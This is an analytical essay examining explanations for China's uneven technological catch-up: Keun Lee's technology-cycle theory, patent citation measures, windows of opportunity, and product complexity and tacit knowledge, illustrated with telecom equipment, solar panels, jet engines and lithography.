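# Short-cycle and long-cycle technologies as an explanation of China's uneven technological catch-up

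## China's uneven record and what an explanation must account for

Technological catch-up is the process by which a latecomer, economists' term for a firm or country that enters an industry late, closes the gap with those already established there. China has been a latecomer in almost every modern industry, and its results vary widely. Its firms now lead the world in telecom equipment and solar panels, but they spent decades well behind the leaders in jet engines for airliners and in the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and have not yet caught up in either.

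This unevenness is puzzling because the same government wanted all four industries to succeed and used many of the same tools, including subsidies and state investment. National characteristics such as China's size, engineers and political system cannot by themselves explain differences between industries, because they are the same for every industry. They can matter only in combination with something that varies. A huge home market, for instance, may help a great deal where customers will accept a cheaper and slightly worse product, but much less where passengers' lives depend on it.

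The South Korean economist Keun Lee looked for the explanation in differences between technologies. In *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up*, Lee (2013) argued that latecomers do best in "short-cycle" technologies, where knowledge goes out of date quickly and the leaders' accumulated stock of it is worth less. Other scholars emphasize moments when a change in technology, demand or policy weakens the established firms, the complexity of the product, or know-how that nobody can fully write down. The dispute matters to governments choosing which industries to enter, and to judging how long a lead in a newer field, such as frontier AI, is likely to last.

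### China's position in four industries

The Chinese company Huawei was the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment in the first half of 2026, ahead of Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson, according to estimates by the market research firm Dell'Oro in IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). In the same period, Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE were two of the five companies that together took 96% of world revenue from the equipment that links mobile phones to the network, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group* (2026).

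China's lead in solar panels is even larger. Chinese factories made 574.5 of the 693.6 gigawatts of panels produced worldwide in 2025, or about 83%, according to the Chinese industry association's figures published in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. The *China 2025 Country Update* from IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar power programme, gives a higher Chinese total from the same association, 620 gigawatts, but the difference does not affect the ranking.

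By contrast, China still relies on a foreign jet engine for the C919, its home-grown single-aisle airliner. The engine, the LEAP-1C, comes from a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The intended Chinese alternative, the CJ-1000A, has completed most of its certification tests and may be certified in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha on 1 December 2026.

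ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. It holds 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, which put a film of water between lens and wafer to print finer patterns, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* (2026). *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, reported that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, had begun producing a Chinese immersion machine by late July 2026, with about five planned for the year and deliveries still to come. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered its first five. Five is a tiny number in either case, and the Chinese machines remain far from matching ASML's.

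### Catching up in sales and catching up in technology

The technological frontier in an industry is the best that anyone can currently design and make. Much of the difficulty for latecomers is that it keeps moving. The generation after immersion lithography uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells EUV machines. China has a prototype, which The Straits Times described as years from production. According to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, ASML has already developed a more precise EUV machine and shipped it to chipmakers for trials. A Chinese firm that matched ASML's current immersion machines tomorrow would still be behind the frontier.

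Market catch-up means closing the gap in share of sales, while technological catch-up means closing the gap with the frontier in what a firm or country can design and make. Either can come years before the other. A latecomer may sell large quantities of a product that it makes with bought machinery and other people's designs, or it may master a design but find no buyers for the product.

Huawei's share of the telecom equipment market depends heavily on which countries are counted. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* puts it at 31% of world revenue in the first half of 2025, against 13% for Nokia. Without the Chinese market, the figures are 21% and 17%. But Huawei also faces political barriers abroad, and its share outside North America was 41% for 2025 as a whole, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud providers boost total telecom in 2025*. Both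 exclusions are reasonable, because market share depends on where a company is allowed to sell as well as on the quality of its equipment. Huawei's first place in all six categories of equipment that Dell'Oro tracks, and its narrow lead outside China, are better evidence of technological catch-up.

A more direct measure for solar panels is efficiency, the share of the energy in sunlight that a cell turns into electricity. IEA PVPS reported that Chinese research institutions set nine world records for efficiency in 2025, certified by an American national laboratory. A record laboratory cell is not a commercial product, but nine records in a year are strong evidence that China does more than assemble panels cheaply.

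It is hard to decide what "can make" should mean for jet engines and lithography machines, because several milestones separate a working prototype from parity and an early one is easily mistaken for a late one. JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times distinguished producing a handful of immersion machines from producing machines fit for mass manufacture. A machine's usefulness to a chip factory depends on the share of good chips, how accurately each printed layer lands on the last, the number of wafers per hour, and whether all this holds up over thousands of runs. As 于 explained, even after the new engine is certified, the C919 fitted with it must go through its own flight tests and certification, and only airline service will show what the engine costs to run and maintain.

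### What patents record and what they miss

Most attempts to measure how technologies differ begin with patents. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a published description. The document also lists earlier patents that bear on whether the invention is new, and each entry in that list is called a patent citation. If a patent from 2010 cites one from 2007 and another from 1985, the cited knowledge was three and twenty-five years old. Lee uses these ages to measure how quickly a field's knowledge becomes outdated.

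Patent citations are a rough record of what an invention drew on. Examiners add some of them, sometimes to documents the inventor never saw, and firms keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. Averages over thousands of patents are therefore more reliable than any single patent's citation list.

A deeper limit is that patents contain codified knowledge, which people can put into words, numbers and drawings. They do not fully convey tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. Anyone can copy the weights, oven temperature and times from a bread recipe, but an experienced baker also knows by touch when to stop kneading. A recipe may include the instruction to knead the dough "until smooth and elastic", but a beginner has to make a few loaves to learn what that means.

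A latecomer that read every patent on jet engines would still need practice to build one. Patent citations can show how quickly the documents in a field go out of date, but they show much less about how much trial and error it takes to make the product after reading them. If two industries have citations of the same average age and China succeeds in only one, tacit knowledge might explain the difference, but evidence for this has to come from outside the patent record.

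### How the explanation can become circular

Cycle length can't explain China's uneven record if it is inferred from that record. Suppose someone says that China took so long over jet engines because they are a long-cycle technology, then cites as evidence that even China, with all its money and engineers, needed decades to master them. "Long-cycle" now means "slow for China to master", so the statement that China lags in long-cycle technologies is true by definition, and no fact about any industry could contradict it.

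In Lee's usage, "long-cycle" refers to the age of the knowledge that new inventions build on, not to how long a product takes to develop or stays in service. The everyday sense of "long" makes these easy to confuse, though few people would equate them outright. The fact that an engine programme has run for many years does not make it long-cycle; patent citations are needed to establish how old the knowledge behind it is.

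Rival theories can also be fitted to the outcome after the fact, perhaps more easily. Citation age can be calculated from patent data, but there is no agreed measure of how "complex" or "tacit" a technology is, so a writer may call a product complex just because a few latecomers have failed to make it. A writer with four or five such ideas can also pick whichever suits the case, such as cycle length for telecom, complexity for engines, and foreign export controls for lithography. Each of these explanations might be right, but if a writer chooses one for each case after the result is known, no result could count against them.

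A theorist who sets an industry's boundaries after seeing the results can always exclude the parts that don't fit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China lags in most types of chipmaking equipment but is gaining share in several. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singled out lithography as the "most stubborn bottleneck". Chipmaking equipment is therefore a partial success or a failure depending on which types are included.

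### What a fair test requires

Sorting industries by features that were visible before the outcome avoids circularity. This is possible for cycle length, at least in principle, because established American, European and Japanese firms had filed many patents before Chinese competitors mattered, and China's later performance could not have affected the citations in those patents. Once Chinese firms file a large part of an industry's patents and cite one another's recent work, they may lower the average age of its citations. A short cycle measured at that point could as easily be a result of catch-up as a cause.

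A theory should also hold for cases it was not built on. Lee developed his from the experience of South Korea and Taiwan, then extended the discussion to China and India. China is therefore a reasonably fresh test, and a demanding one, because it differs from South Korea and Taiwan in ways unrelated to citations. *Industrial catch-up in China* (Lee, Gao and Li, 2017) attributes whatever is unusual in the Chinese pattern to the country's size, which gives it bargaining power when it seeks technology from foreign firms. But Lee, Gao and Li had by then studied four Chinese sectors, including cars, mobile phones and semiconductors, so those results are weaker confirmation than results from industries or years that nobody had examined when the theory took shape.

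Four industries are too few to provide much evidence for an explanation. Someone who knew only that China had succeeded in two of them would pick the right two by chance one time in six. The four are also a poor sample of Chinese industry, because they are convenient illustrations with unusually clear outcomes. Several theories also sort them in much the same way. If telecom equipment and solar panels differ from jet engines in cycle length, complexity and the amount of tacit knowledge, the comparison supports all three explanations equally. The informative cases are those for which the theories predict different outcomes, such as a complex product that China mastered quickly or a fast-changing technology in which the leaders stayed ahead.

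Lee and colleagues concluded that a sector's technology affects a latecomer's chances of catching up, but that the outcome also depends on what governments and firms do. On this sensible view, a single exception does not refute the theory, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the link between smoking and disease. But a defender could also use it to blame every wrong prediction on a bad ministry or a badly run company. The claim about chances is meaningful only if the theory's correct predictions outnumber the exceptions, and if there is evidence, beyond the failure itself, that governments or firms were to blame.

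The remaining requirement concerns how long catch-up takes. "China lags in long-cycle technologies" can mean that it will always lag or that it will need longer to catch up. A latecomer that starts ten years behind will close the gap in ten years if it covers two years' worth of the leaders' progress in every calendar year. If it covers one and a quarter, closing the gap will take forty years. If it covers exactly one, the gap will never close, even though the latecomer's products keep improving. A gap of *G* years takes *G*/(*s* − 1) years to close, where *s* is the latecomer's pace relative to the frontier and *s* > 1. For the first decade or two, the forty-year case looks much like the one in which the gap never closes.

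Lee's theory, in which latecomers enter short-cycle fields first and long-cycle ones later, implies a longer lag in long-cycle fields, but not a permanent one. A Chinese engine in airline service would therefore not contradict it. But the theory must specify how much longer the lag should be, or at least the order in which industries should catch up, and the milestone must be fixed in advance. Analysts cited in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) expected no mass production of the CJ-1000A until around 2030, some two or three years after its likely certification. The choice of milestone makes a bigger difference for immersion lithography. Chinese production began in 2026, but a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, cited by Tom's Hardware, put Chinese machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

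## Technology cycles and windows of opportunity

Lee's explanation depends on technology cycle time, the average age of the earlier patents that patents in a field cite. Lee and Lee (2018), in *The National Innovation System (NIS) and Readiness for the 4th Industrial Revolution*, measured it as the mean gap between a patent's application year and those of the patents it cites.

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent in 2020 and cites patents from 2017, 2015 and 2010. The gaps are three, five and ten years, so the mean lag is six. For a patent from year *t* that cites *n* earlier patents, from years *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the formula is

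cycle time = [(*t* − *t*₁) + (*t* − *t*₂) + … + (*t* − *t*ₙ)] / *n*

A field's cycle time is the average over all patents in that field, and a country's cycle time is the average over all patents by its inventors.

A six-year citation lag is hard to interpret on its own because lags can rise or fall in every field at once. Relative cycle time corrects for this by dividing a lag by the average for all patents of the same period. If that average is eight years, the relative cycle time here is 6/8, or 0.75, so the invention builds on knowledge a quarter younger than average.

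Lee and Lee used American patents for every country, since national patent offices apply different standards, and counted citations up to 25 years back. This cut-off affects slow fields most because it excludes older citations, such as one to a 40-year-old patent, so it understates the difference in average lag between slow and fast fields. Some analysts prefer the median lag, five years in the example, because a single very old citation has little effect on it.

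Electronics and telecom have short cycles by this measure, while machine tools and medicines have long ones. A long cycle means that new inventions in a field still build on old ones. It does not mean that the field is advanced or profitable, since textiles and clothing also have long cycles.

### Why short cycles might help a latecomer

Established firms own patents and have years of experience with the technology behind them. If new inventions still build on twenty-year-old ones, a newcomer must license the older technology or find a way around it, and learn what its rivals learned two decades ago. If the useful knowledge is only a few years old, the newcomer has much less to license and learn.

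Lee (2024), in *National Innovation Systems and Alternative Pathways for Latecomers*, argued that this lowers the barriers to entering short-cycle fields. New technologies also arrive more often there, so a latecomer that misses one generation doesn't have to wait long for the next.

Once local firms have entered, they rely less on foreign patents and start to build on one another's work, which Lee calls the localization of knowledge. A rough sign of this is the share of a country's citations that go to its own patents. China's share rose from 11.7% in 1998–2002 to 40.7% in 2008–2012, according to *A Comparative Study of Sustainable Transition from Catch-up to Post Catch-up* (2020), which compared China with South Korea. Part of such a rise is automatic, because a country with more patents has more of its own to cite. Repeated entry into new fields also widens the range of technologies in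 which a country can invent.

With these abilities, a latecomer can enter long-cycle fields, where the barriers that would have kept it out earlier now help protect it from the next latecomer. This route is a detour because rich countries mostly specialize in long-cycle fields, so a latecomer that follows Lee's advice initially moves away from the specialization it wants. South Korea and Taiwan made textiles and clothing before the mid-1980s, then entered electronics, semiconductors and digital television. From the 2000s the South Korean government promoted biotechnology, which by 2018 had produced patents but, in Lee and Lee's judgement, no great commercial success.

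Short technology cycles help only latecomers with enough absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it. This is because rapid technological change makes some of their own knowledge obsolete as well as the leaders'. A firm that needs six years to learn how to make a product will never make a competitive one if the product changes completely every four years, unless some of its learning carries over.

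Lee (2013) pointed out in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap* that many firms in developing countries do no research and development (R&D) at all, whereas standard arguments for research subsidies assume that firms do some but too little. He proposed that these firms first learn to operate foreign technology through licences, foreign investment or public laboratories. They would then set up their own laboratories and develop products jointly with more experienced partners. Only after learning to do R&D in this way would they try leapfrogging, which means entering a new generation of technology without first mastering the old one.

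Some evidence from individual firms fits the mechanism. *Patterns of Catch-up in Technologies and Markets*, a study from Seoul National University, found that latecomers in short-cycle sectors drew on recent technologies as they caught up. In sectors where generations changed less often, latecomers tended to gradually improve existing technology. Both approaches can produce progress, but only the first spares latecomers from having to master much of the leaders' older knowledge.

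### Evidence from Korean and Taiwanese patents

The most relevant evidence for China's uneven record compares technologies within the same country. Park and Lee (2006), in *Linking the technological regime to the technological catch-up*, used American patents to identify the patent classes (categories of inventions) in which South Korea and Taiwan had caught up. Catch-up was more likely in classes with shorter cycle times, and also in those with a larger initial stock of knowledge.

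Among the classes where catch-up was likely, its speed depended on other features, including how easily latecomers could access the relevant knowledge and appropriability, the degree to which inventors can keep the returns from an invention instead of losing them to imitators. A short cycle might therefore help to predict whether a latecomer catches up, but be of little help in predicting how long it will take.

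The two economies also differed in which technologies suited them. Korean firms, mostly large conglomerates, did better where appropriability was low and advances depended heavily on mastering earlier ones (high cumulativeness). Taiwan's smaller and more specialized firms did better in the opposite conditions. If the same technology can suit one latecomer and not another, no property of the technology can by itself determine whether a latecomer catches up.

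This design suits the question better than comparing countries, because a country's characteristics are the same for every class. But Lee developed his theory from South Korea and Taiwan, and catching up in patents is not the same as making a competitive product. The result also depends on whether cycle time measures obsolescence, which is less certain than it looks.

### Fast growth can look like fast obsolescence

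In two hypothetical fields, inventors find every patent from the previous 20 years equally useful and never cite anything older, so knowledge lasts equally long in both. One field produces the same number of patents every year, so all citation lags from one to 20 years are equally common, and the mean lag is 10.5 years.

The other field grows by 30% a year. Last year's patents are then about 146 times as numerous as those from 20 years ago, and most citations go to recent patents simply because most patents are recent. If *g* is the growth rate and *k* runs from 1 to 20,

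mean lag = Σ *k*(1 + *g*)^−*k* / Σ (1 + *g*)^−*k*

With *g* = 0.3, the mean lag is about 4.2 years. An analyst would conclude that knowledge went out of date more than twice as fast in the growing field as in the other, although each old patent was just as useful in both.

Dividing by the average for all patents does not solve this, because it corrects only for trends common to all fields. A better correction would divide the number of citations to patents of each age by the number of patents of that age available to cite. In the example, this ratio is the same for every age in both fields.

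A field can be short-cycle both because it is growing quickly and because its older products become obsolete, as has happened in electronics. But growth may help latecomers in a different way from the one Lee describes. A growing field has new customers whom no established firm yet serves, and demand may exceed what the leaders can supply. Park and Lee's correlation could then be real even if the age of the knowledge had little effect on catch-up.

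The two accounts lead to different predictions for a field that grows fast while its old knowledge stays useful. Latecomers should do well there if cycle time is only a proxy for growth, but they should struggle if their advantage comes from obsolescence. The same ambiguity affects any young field where patents are increasing rapidly, including AI.

### Evidence from 32 economies

Lee and his colleagues also compared whole countries. They calculated five measures from the US patents of 32 economies, which accounted for more than 97% of all US patents. The measures were cycle time, localization, the range of fields in which an economy patents, how widely its patents are spread among inventors, and how many fields an average patent draws on. They then used a statistical procedure to group economies with similar values. The United States and Japan did not fit any group. The following averages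 are for 2008–2015.

| Group | Economies | Relative cycle time | Yearly growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mature | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland | 1.11 | 0.04% |
| Small, rich | Finland, Israel, Netherlands, Sweden | 1.02 | 0.21% |
| Balanced catch-up | Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore, Spain | 1.00 | 1.52% |
| Short-cycle catch-up | China, South Korea, Taiwan | 0.84 | 4.39% |
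| "Trapped" | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece, Malaysia, Mexico, Portugal, South Africa, Thailand | 1.17 | 0.74% |

The balanced catch-up economies belong to a group that also includes Denmark, India, Norway and Russia. "Trapped" refers to the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich.

Part of the contrast between 4.39% and 0.74%, which appears to support Lee strongly, comes from Greece and Portugal. Without those two, the "trapped" economies grew by 1.51% a year, according to Lee's figures. The balanced catch-up group grew at almost the same rate in these years, 1.52%, although its relative cycle time was much shorter, by about 0.17.

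This leaves the fast growth of only three economies to explain, including China, which was still much poorer than the other two and so had more room to grow by adopting existing techniques. India grew 5.1% a year between 2008 and 2017 without belonging to the short-cycle group. But it is not a clear counterexample, because computers and communications rose from less than 15% of its US patents in the early 2000s to more than 60% by the mid-2010s.

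Lee and his colleagues then looked at the longer period from 1984 to 2015, divided into eight four-year spans. Their regressions, which estimate how growth varies with a country's other characteristics, showed the same order. The short-cycle group grew fastest, followed by the balanced catch-up group, while the "trapped" economies grew more slowly than the large mature ones.

The longer period makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of the years after the 2008 financial crisis. But the regressions estimated the effect of belonging to a group, not of cycle time alone, so membership of the short-cycle group also captures everything else that China, South Korea and Taiwan had in common, such as determined export promotion and state support for research. The short-cycle group also had an average of 8,426 American patents a year, compared with 58 in the "trapped" group.

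Causation may also run the other way. A country whose electronics firms succeed will file many electronics patents, and these will shorten its average cycle time. Short cycles also cannot explain China's early growth, which was already rapid in the 1980s. The country moved into short-cycle fields in the 1990s and joined the short-cycle group only in the mid-2000s. That earlier growth, based on cheap labour, does not contradict Lee's theory, which mainly concerns growth beyond the middle-income stage.

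The relationship between cycle length and growth differs between groups of countries. In East Asia, faster growth went with short-cycle specialization, as Lee and Lee recounted from Lee's earlier work. In rich countries and in other middle-income countries, it went with long-cycle specialization. Lee's explanation is that the rich countries were in valuable long-cycle industries such as medicines, and the middle-income ones in less valuable ones such as clothing. That would explain the difference in their incomes, but not why middle-income countries outside East Asia, which are also latecomers, grew faster when they specialized in long cycles. Perhaps they lacked the absorptive capacity to benefit from short-cycle technologies, but that would need to be measured separately.

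Lee acknowledges that some latecomers succeeded without taking the detour. Ireland, Spain, Singapore and Hong Kong caught up without specializing heavily in either kind of technology. He suggests that they faced lower barriers because they started earlier and richer, and that they made good use of foreign companies and service industries. Chile and Malaysia are more surprising because they belong to the "trapped" group, yet by 2013 they had passed 40% of American income per person, the upper limit of the range Lee uses to define the trap. Salmon, wine, palm oil and other resource-based products helped them do so.

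Lee answers that these industries also had low entry barriers for countries that had the resources. That seems right, but it makes the theory more general and cycle time less important to it. The advice becomes to enter industries where barriers are low, and a short cycle is one of several reasons they can be low. Predicting where China will succeed then requires measuring the other reasons as well.

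A better test for China would use each field's cycle time from before Chinese competitors mattered and account for the field's growth rate.

### China's turn towards longer cycles

The detour implies that a latecomer's average cycle time falls as it enters short-cycle fields and rises as it moves on to long-cycle ones. Lee found roughly this pattern in the combined average for China, South Korea and Taiwan, which fell from the mid-1980s, stopped falling around the mid-2000s and then rose slightly.

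Lee and Lee (2021), in *Catching-up national innovations systems (NIS) in China and post-catching-up NIS in Korea*, tested whether growth followed the same sequence. Growth was associated with a move into short-cycle technologies in China and with a move into long-cycle ones in South Korea and Taiwan since the 2000s, which is the order the detour requires. But a theory that predicts that short cycles help before a turning point and long ones help after it can fit either result, unless the turning point can be dated independently. Lee raised this problem in a chapter of his 2013 book, *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, where he asked how anyone could recognize a real turning point when cycle times always fluctuate, and whether every successful latecomer should be expected to have one.

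*A Comparative Study of Sustainable Transition from Catch-up to Post Catch-up* reports that China's average lag was 10.50 years in 1998–2002, 9.74 in 2003–2007 and 10.53 in 2008–2012. It changed from falling to rising between 2006 and 2008. At first sight, this pattern confirms the detour.

However, a country's average can rise either because its inventors move into fields with longer lags or because lags grow in the fields where they already work. Only a move between fields is a detour. The fall in China's average coincided with such a move. In 2003–2007, eight of the ten classes in which China had the most patents came under the broad headings that cover electronics and computing, far more than in the previous five years.

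No comparable move accompanied the later rise. Electronics and computing still dominated China's patents in 2008–2012, and the study found no convincing evidence that medicines or biotechnology had lengthened the average. Instead, lags had grown within electronics. The same happened in South Korea, where the average rose from 7.54 to 10.30 years over the whole period and the lag for semiconductor devices rose slightly more, from 6.37 to 9.33. Lags also rose worldwide in all four classes the study compared, two in electronics and computing and two in chemistry and medicine.

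Lee's figures are relative to the world average, so a worldwide rise cannot explain the slight upturn he found. But slower growth could also have caused it, so the upturn alone does not show that China had changed fields. In the imaginary field of equally useful patents, the mean lag would lengthen from 4.2 to 7.5 years if growth fell from 30% to 10% a year and stayed there. The study also measured lags between publication dates, and these lags grow when a patent office takes longer to process applications. The evidence up to 2012 is therefore much stronger for China's entry into short-cycle fields than for its move to long-cycle ones.

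### Three kinds of window

Cycle time describes a field but does not explain why leadership changes in a particular year. Many scholars of catch-up explain the timing by windows of opportunity, which are changes that temporarily weaken established firms' advantages. The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete introduced the idea in 1988, arguing that latecomers could leapfrog the leaders when a new technological era began, since much of what the leaders knew and owned belonged to the old one.

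Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, extended the idea of windows of opportunity from technology to demand and government policy, and from entering an industry to leading it. They argue that cheap labour and gradual learning can bring a latecomer into an industry and some way up its ranks, but that overtaking the leaders usually requires a window of opportunity and a good response to it.

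The move from analogue to digital television opened a technology window for South Korean firms. Japanese companies had led in analogue sets, but their experience lost much of its value when the technology changed. South Korean firms and public researchers formed a consortium, followed the negotiations over technical standards in the advanced countries, and developed a digital set that worked with the standard eventually chosen. They had not invented the underlying technology, but they were ready to use it when the change came.

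Demand windows can open without major technical change. Canada's Bombardier took the lead in regional jets in the 1990s, when airlines wanted aircraft with about 50 seats and the European leaders were making larger ones. Demand later moved back towards 70 to 120 seats, and Brazil's Embraer overtook Bombardier in 2005. A downturn can also open a demand window. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO bought modern equipment cheaply for its second mill after the oil shock of the late 1970s, because foreign firms short of business were more willing to sell.

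A government opens a policy window when it changes the rules in favour of newcomers, for example by taxing foreign firms more heavily or restricting their entry. Rich countries do this too. European support for a single digital mobile standard, GSM, helped Finland's Nokia overtake the American company Motorola in 1998. Different kinds of window often overlap, and here digital technology and a rapid increase in private phone users also mattered. The regional jet market also depended on agreements between American airlines and their pilots' unions, which limited the size of aircraft that subcontracted pilots could fly.

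### How incumbents respond

A window gives latecomers a chance to overtake only if the incumbents, the firms already established in the industry, fail to use it. Motorola kept investing in analogue phones after digital ones had arrived. American steelmakers kept their existing furnaces while Japanese firms adopted and improved a faster Austrian process, the basic oxygen furnace. Lee and Malerba call this the "incumbent trap".

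Established firms can have good reasons to delay adopting a new technology. It often costs more at first and works less well than the old one, and the firm that gets the most out of the old one has the least reason to switch. Waiting may be reasonable given the information available and still turn out to be disastrous, and Lee and Malerba acknowledge that it can be hard to tell such a decision from a mistake.

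Some incumbents do use the window. Digital technology helped to end Motorola's lead in mobile phones, but Japan's Canon and Nikon kept theirs in cameras. Lee and Malerba argue that this was because a digital single-lens reflex camera was largely the same machine as its film predecessor. Only the parts that captured, stored and displayed the image were substantially new, and by then the Japanese makers and their suppliers had considerable experience with those as well. Mirrorless cameras made more of that experience obsolete, and by the early 2010s they had helped Sony, Panasonic and Samsung to gain ground. Whether incumbents keep their lead depends on how much of their knowledge a change makes useless, which neither cycle time nor the novelty of the technology measures directly.

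Latecomers can respond to a window of opportunity by following the leaders' path at lower cost, skipping a stage of it, or taking a new path that the leaders have not chosen. The last two are forms of leapfrogging and require considerable ability. In the 1970s, a window opened in the steel industry as a new casting process became available, but POSCO was too inexperienced to use the process, so it learned with mature Japanese technology first.

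The usual outcome in Lee and Malerba's framework is a cycle in which a latecomer enters, gradually catches up, forges ahead and eventually falls behind a newer challenger. Sometimes the catch-up is aborted because the latecomer cannot move on to more valuable products or lacks good suppliers, universities or finance. Ireland's software industry, for example, began to catch up with America's but never took the lead. In other cases the incumbent keeps its position, shares it with the newcomer, or loses it and later regains it, as Italian winemakers did in the 2000s. Lee and Malerba define catching up by market share, so these outcomes do not necessarily reflect technological catch-up.

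### How well the theory of windows has been tested

Lee and Malerba drew on studies of mobile phones, memory chips, cameras, regional jets, steel and wine. They classify 11 of the 14 episodes in these studies as changes of leadership. The cases show in detail how latecomers can win, but because leadership changed at least once in all six industries, they cannot show how often windows open without a change of leadership. Measuring that would require identifying windows without looking at the outcome and counting the ones that latecomers failed to use.

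Windows are also easy to find after the fact, because technology, demand and policy are always changing somewhere in an industry. Lee and Malerba note that latecomers can themselves bring about favourable policy through lobbying, or create new demand through their own research and marketing. The window is then partly a result of the latecomer's strength, rather than an outside event that explains it.

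Lee and Malerba discuss a computer simulation, based on mobile phones and semiconductors, that makes the argument more precise. Leadership tended to change when a new technology was highly disruptive, incumbents stuck to the old one, and latecomers adopted the new one quickly or learned faster. Other settings produced the aborted, shared and restored forms of leadership. For example, a small window could leave latecomers without enough momentum to keep up. The simulation shows that the framework is coherent and that a few assumptions can generate all these outcomes, but not which assumptions are true of a real industry.

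Researchers who study clean-energy industries also object that work on these cycles has concentrated on mature industries and neglected industries' early years. Before an industry settles on a standard design, nobody can say which firm has the best technology, because nobody knows which technology will win. There may also be little demand until governments create a market. At that stage every country is something of a latecomer, and there are few incumbents to fall into a trap. Market share may then be the only usable measure of leadership, though a lead in sales is a poor guide to who will be ahead once the technology has settled.

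The ideas of cycle length and windows of opportunity overlap. A field whose knowledge dates quickly should have frequent technology windows, so Huawei's rise past Ericsson could support both. They differ when demand or policy opens a window in a slow-moving field, which Lee's theory would not predict. They also differ when technology changes quickly but incumbents are good at using each change. Memory chips had a new generation every three or four years, yet South Korean firms took the lead in 1993 and kept it for more than two decades.

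## Complex products and knowledge that cannot be written down

Explanations based on cycle time and windows of opportunity take little account of what a latecomer is trying to make. Factories produce nearly identical solar panels in huge numbers. Jet engines have thousands of interacting parts and sell in far smaller numbers, to airlines that expect years of reliable service. Some scholars think such differences matter more than how quickly knowledge goes out of date. They explain uneven catch-up by the complexity of products and by know-how that people cannot fully put into words.

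### Products that firms build in projects

Mike Hobday's *Product complexity, innovation and industrial organisation* (1998) drew attention to complex product systems, which are costly, engineering-intensive products built in small numbers from many customised, interacting parts. *The Economics of System Integration* (Dosi, Hobday and colleagues, 2002) gave aircraft, air traffic control systems and most mobile communication systems as examples.

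Firms usually build these products in projects, often through temporary alliances with other firms. The buyers are few, large and expert, and they take part in the design. An air force may change its requirements while engineers are still working on the aircraft. Innovation continues after delivery, and the product's life cycle lasts more than ten years, according to *経営学輪講 Hobday (1998)*, 向井's (2014) review of Hobday's article.

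A mass producer, by contrast, can learn from every unit it makes. A phone factory can change a soldering temperature in the morning, count the faulty phones in the afternoon and adjust the temperature again, and a failed experiment ruins only a few phones. Suppose a manufacturer learns about the same amount each time its total output doubles. Its output doubles almost 20 times over the first million units, but fewer than seven times over the first hundred. The builder of a complex product may also wait years for its next order. By then some of its engineers will have left, and the new buyer may want something different.

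### How complexity slows a latecomer

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Among *n* components, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might affect each other, which is 44,850 pairs for 300 components and about 45 billion for 300,000.

Most of these pairs never interact, and designers reduce the number that do by dividing a product into modules with standard connections. But a latecomer doesn't know which interactions matter, and it can't learn this by copying the parts one by one. A copied pump might work perfectly on a test bench and still make a neighbouring pipe vibrate until it cracks.

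Systems integration is the ability to combine different parts and fields of knowledge into a working product. Dosi and colleagues describe how aircraft engine makers buy many of their parts from suppliers. One industry expert put the suppliers' share at 60–80% of an engine's value. Yet the engine makers kept and even widened their broad knowledge of the technologies involved, because they had to specify the parts, test them and make them work together. A latecomer can therefore become a good supplier of engine parts without coming close to being able to make a whole engine.

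Systems integrators may also survive technological changes that ruin their suppliers. In flight simulators, radical changes badly hurt component makers but barely affected the firms that put the simulators together. Such a change opens a window of opportunity for new component makers, but not necessarily for new integrators. Telecom equipment is a partial exception, because much of the integration has moved into the chips, which makes the equipment maker's broad knowledge less important.

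Many faults in a complex product appear only when all of it runs together, by which time they are expensive to fix. Very small differences in the quality of parts can also have a large effect on the whole product. Suppose a product has 300,000 parts and fails if any one of them fails. If each part has a 99.999% chance of working, the whole product has about a 5% chance (0.99999^300,000). If each part has a 99.99999% chance, the product has about a 97% chance. Real aircraft do much better than this because their vital parts have backups, but the example shows how a latecomer with very good parts can still have an unreliable product.

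Finally, buyers want evidence of reliable service, which only products already in use can provide. A newcomer without sales lacks this evidence and therefore struggles to make sales.

A government can break this circle by buying for its own use. *Research on Influencing Factors of Catch-Up in Complex Product Systems* (2024) examined the part of China's crewed space programme that develops scientific instruments and experiments. According to the study, which relied on the programme's own managers for access, this part began far behind and now leads the world in some areas. The state paid for everything, so the programme never had to win over sceptical commercial customers.

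### Know-how that stays with people

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used riding a bicycle as an example. Physics gives an exact rule for how sharply to steer at a given speed and lean, but nobody learns to ride from it.

Groups have tacit knowledge too. Nobody in the US Navy can list, in order, every task needed to launch an aircraft from a carrier, according to Acquisition Talk's *The reason bureaucratic planning doesn’t resolve weapons risk* (2021). Part of that knowledge exists only in the crew's minds.

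Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down. When Ford developed the assembly line, it broke skilled work into simple tasks, which meant spelling out what workers had known how to do. The company let outsiders publish its methods, and other industries copied them.

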